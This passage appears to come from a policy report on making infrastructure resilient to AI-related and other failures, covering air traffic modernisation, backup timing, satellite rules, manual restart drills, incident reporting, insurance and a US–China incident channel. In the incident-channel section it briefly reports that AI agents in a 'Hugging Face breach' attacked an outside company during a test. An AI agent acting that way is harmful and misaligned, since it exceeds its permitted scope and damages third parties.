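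A second supplier costs money and adds another system to protect. Its AI may also make the same mistakes as the first supplier's, as suggested by the correlated forecasts of different AI models. An operator that can afford only one extra safeguard should usually choose a simple fallback that needs no AI, because it works both when a supplier withdraws and when several models make the same error.

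#### Replacing old air traffic equipment

Congress gave the FAA $12.5 billion in 2025 to modernise air traffic control, and the administration asked for more after the ground stop. The case for new equipment is strong because old devices could not handle the flood of messages in November, and makers eventually stop repairing old products. For example, Hindustan Times' *How AI Can Prevent More System Outages* reports that when researchers disclosed flaws in the programming language PHP, most exposed web servers ran versions too old for an official patch.

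But the replacement work itself triggered the ground stop. During the transition, old and new devices must share a network that nobody designed for both, and each installation could introduce an error. If the first 69 routers were typical, about 50 of the 3,600 conversions would go wrong. Because the sample is so small, the 95% range runs from about one to nearly 280. L3Harris's record elsewhere suggests a number near the low end, and most bad installations would not ground any flights.

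More money could increase this risk if it pays only for faster work, but it would reduce the risk if it also paid for testing old and new devices together, working at quiet times, checking the backup line first and restoring the old setup when an installation fails. The *Hindustan Times* article proposes using AI to find and rank the network's weak points before repairs begin. This might have helped in Arkansas, where officials thought the site was too remote to matter. However, the ranking would depend on accurate records of what connects to what, and it would also be useful to attackers.

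### Space, timing and maps

#### Backup time and signals that prove their origin

Britain promised about £70 million in 2025 for eLoran, a network of ground transmitters that broadcasts time and position. Its low-frequency signals are far stronger on the ground than satellite signals, so a small jammer cannot easily block them. The US Congress ordered a land-based backup for GPS time in 2018, subject to funding, but the government missed the two-year deadline.

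Phone networks would probably benefit first, because many masts lose accurate time long before an exchange does. A shared signal may be cheaper than better clocks for each company, and companies could also use it to detect errors in their own clocks, though critics can reasonably ask why taxpayers should protect companies that could buy better clocks themselves. If eLoran prevented 5% of the £1.4 billion loss from a one-day outage in Britain, it would save £70 million, roughly its cost. But most of that estimated loss comes from disrupted navigation on roads and at sea, which a timing signal alone would not prevent.

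Authentication helps receivers detect false navigation signals. Since July 2025, Galileo has offered a free service in which each satellite attaches a code to its navigation data and releases the key for checking it a short time later. A spoofer who invents new data cannot produce the right code before the key is public. The receiver needs suitable software. It also needs to know the approximate time so that it can reject data that arrive after the key is released.

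Authenticating satellite navigation signals does not stop jamming, nor does it fully stop an attacker who records real signals and rebroadcasts them with a slight delay, because their codes are genuine. Authentication is still worth adding where receivers can support it, since it blocks simpler attacks at low cost. Aircraft and power grids also need a source of position or time that does not come from satellites.

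#### Orbital rules

The FCC requires operators to remove new satellites from low orbit within five years of the end of their mission; an older guideline allowed 25. The rule also applies to foreign satellites that serve the US market. It works well for satellites that still respond to commands, but operators cannot steer a dead one out of orbit, and at 800 km or higher, atmospheric drag may take centuries to bring it down. For very large fleets, limits on altitude and failure rates may therefore matter more than the disposal deadline.

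Satellite operators also need to know where others plan to move. The US Commerce Department has been building a civilian traffic coordination system to take over some of the military's collision warnings, although the administration proposed in 2025 to end its funding. The system cannot make Chinese or Russian operators share their plans, but it could still prevent many conflicting maneuvers, because agreements with SpaceX alone would cover most of the expected dangerous passes.

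The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, would require operators to use collision-warning services, limit debris and manage cyber risks. It would also apply to foreign companies that sell services in the EU, and the US government has objected to the burden on American firms. Common rules would reduce the incentive for operators to choose the most lenient country, but most duties would not begin until 2030. By then, operators may already have launched many of the satellites the rules are meant to control.

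#### Do AI laws reach these systems?

EU rules mostly do not cover AI in space systems. The AI Act's high-risk list, as Sharma and Pursiainen describe it, does not name space systems. The critical entities directive does, but it covers mainly ground stations, not satellites. A public satellite communications network might count as digital infrastructure, but software that steers satellites around debris has no category of its own. The Act also excludes systems that serve only military purposes.

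Rules for frontier models may not cover smaller, specialised AI programs. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than a program for steering satellites or recognising buildings in images is likely to need. A small program could therefore move thousands of satellites without meeting the definition of a frontier model. Space and aviation regulators are better placed to oversee these uses, because they can judge a manoeuvre or a map by its effect, whether or not AI produced it.

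### After failure

Casper and Mindermann made resilience a separate research priority because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. RAND (2026) likewise argues that the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover should be the central goal of AI policy.

#### People and restart drills

Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that employers may stop training people if they expect permanent automation soon, and proposes a reserve of people who can still do essential work. Engineers repaired all six large outages by hand, which supports the idea. Paying people to keep skills they rarely use is expensive, but an operator can start with a few critical tasks and test them in regular exercises. A reserve would be of little use if a company had removed the manual controls.

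Small operators need simpler options. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project running until 10 December 2026, looks for ways to protect life-saving services that have little money for cybersecurity. Its organisers expect many good solutions to lie outside cybersecurity. For instance, a water utility might keep a hand-operated valve or a tank that fills by gravity.

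Grid operators already have to prepare to restart the grid after a blackout. American rules require power stations that can start without outside electricity to be tested at least once every three years. By 31 December 2026, Britain's system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all of it within five days. Drills cover only parts of the process because operators can't shut down a whole country's grid to practise. Spain and Portugal showed that the methods work when they restored power after the 2025 blackout, although they had help from neighbours. Drills would be more informative if operators also ran them without AI tools and satellite timing signals.

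#### Reporting what went wrong

The EU's NIS2 directive already requires early warnings of cyber incidents. In the United States, a 2022 law requires critical infrastructure operators to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules. Reports help only if they contain the right facts, and an operator can easily leave out AI's role in an incident.

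techUK suggests adding AI to existing reporting systems instead of creating new ones, and mapping where operators use it. This answers much of the complaint about paperwork. Regulators could add questions about AI's role and whether staff could have done the work without it. They should collect near misses too, since the failed router installation of 21 October might have been a useful warning. Companies may hide mistakes if they fear lawsuits, so confidential reporting, as in aviation, would probably reveal more than a public list.

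#### Insurance for losses that insurers exclude

The US terrorism insurance programme shows how a public backstop could work. Each insurer first pays losses up to 20% of the premiums it earned on the covered policies in the previous year, and the government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $700 million in losses would pay $300 million and the government $400 million. The programme can cover a cyberattack that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, but not an accidental software failure.

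US officials have studied a federal insurance backstop for catastrophic cyberattacks since 2022, but Congress has not created one. Some economists and insurers want one because, under Lloyd's rules on state attacks, companies may have no private cover for the worst events. Payouts would help companies survive an outage but would not shorten it, and a guarantee might encourage them to spend less on security. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by making companies bear the first losses and by covering only those that test their backups.

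#### Talking to a rival government

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, with further talks due by November. The channel could help if an AI system from one country damaged infrastructure in the other and officials had to decide quickly whether the damage was deliberate. They could plausibly mistake an accident for an attack, since the agents in the Hugging Face breach attacked an outside company during a test.

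A channel works only if both sides use it, and in February 2023 China declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. Officials may also lie, or not yet know what their own companies' systems have done. The channel is still worth having because it costs little and could prevent a serious error, but it has no public record of success.

#### Planning for the worst cases

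The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires a risk assessment, which RAND delivered in 2024. Officials must also update federal emergency plans with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs, and test that strategy in an exercise. The plans can cover effects, such as a month without power or phones, without specifying the cause.

An exercise could show whether fuel reaches hospitals when payments fail, or whether two agencies expect to use the same generators, but not how people behave after weeks of real shortage. The SC Media commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* argues that leaders should stop assuming deterrence will prevent disruptive cyberattacks. That is a good reason to practise recovery, but not to spend less on preventing attacks.

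### Measures and the risks they address

| Measure | Main risk it addresses | Helps even if AI's role proves small? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | New attack abilities reach the public without warning | No |
| Early access and funding for defenders | Software flaws stay open | Yes, especially the funding |
| Slowing frontier development | Attacks improve faster than defences | Hardly |
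| Reports and audits by AI developers | Companies overlook or hide dangerous incidents | Hardly |
| Limits on AI controllers | Unsafe or conflicting commands | Partly, since they also suit ordinary automation |
| NIS2, critical entities directive and DORA | Break-ins and weak backups | Yes |
| Staged updates | One fault reaches every user at once | Yes |
| Different suppliers and simple fallbacks | Many operators fail together | Yes |
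| Careful replacement of old equipment | Ageing systems and faulty installations | Yes |
| Backup timing and authenticated signals | Jamming, spoofing and satellite faults | Yes |
| Orbital disposal and traffic rules | Collisions and debris | Yes |
| Manual operation and restart drills | Long outages | Yes |
| Incident reporting by operators | Repeated failures and unnoticed near misses | Yes |
| Public insurance backstop | Losses that private insurers exclude | Yes |
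| US–China incident channel | One government mistakes an accident for an attack | Partly, if it also handles ordinary cyber incidents |
| Planning for catastrophes | Shortages of food, water, fuel and medicine | Yes |
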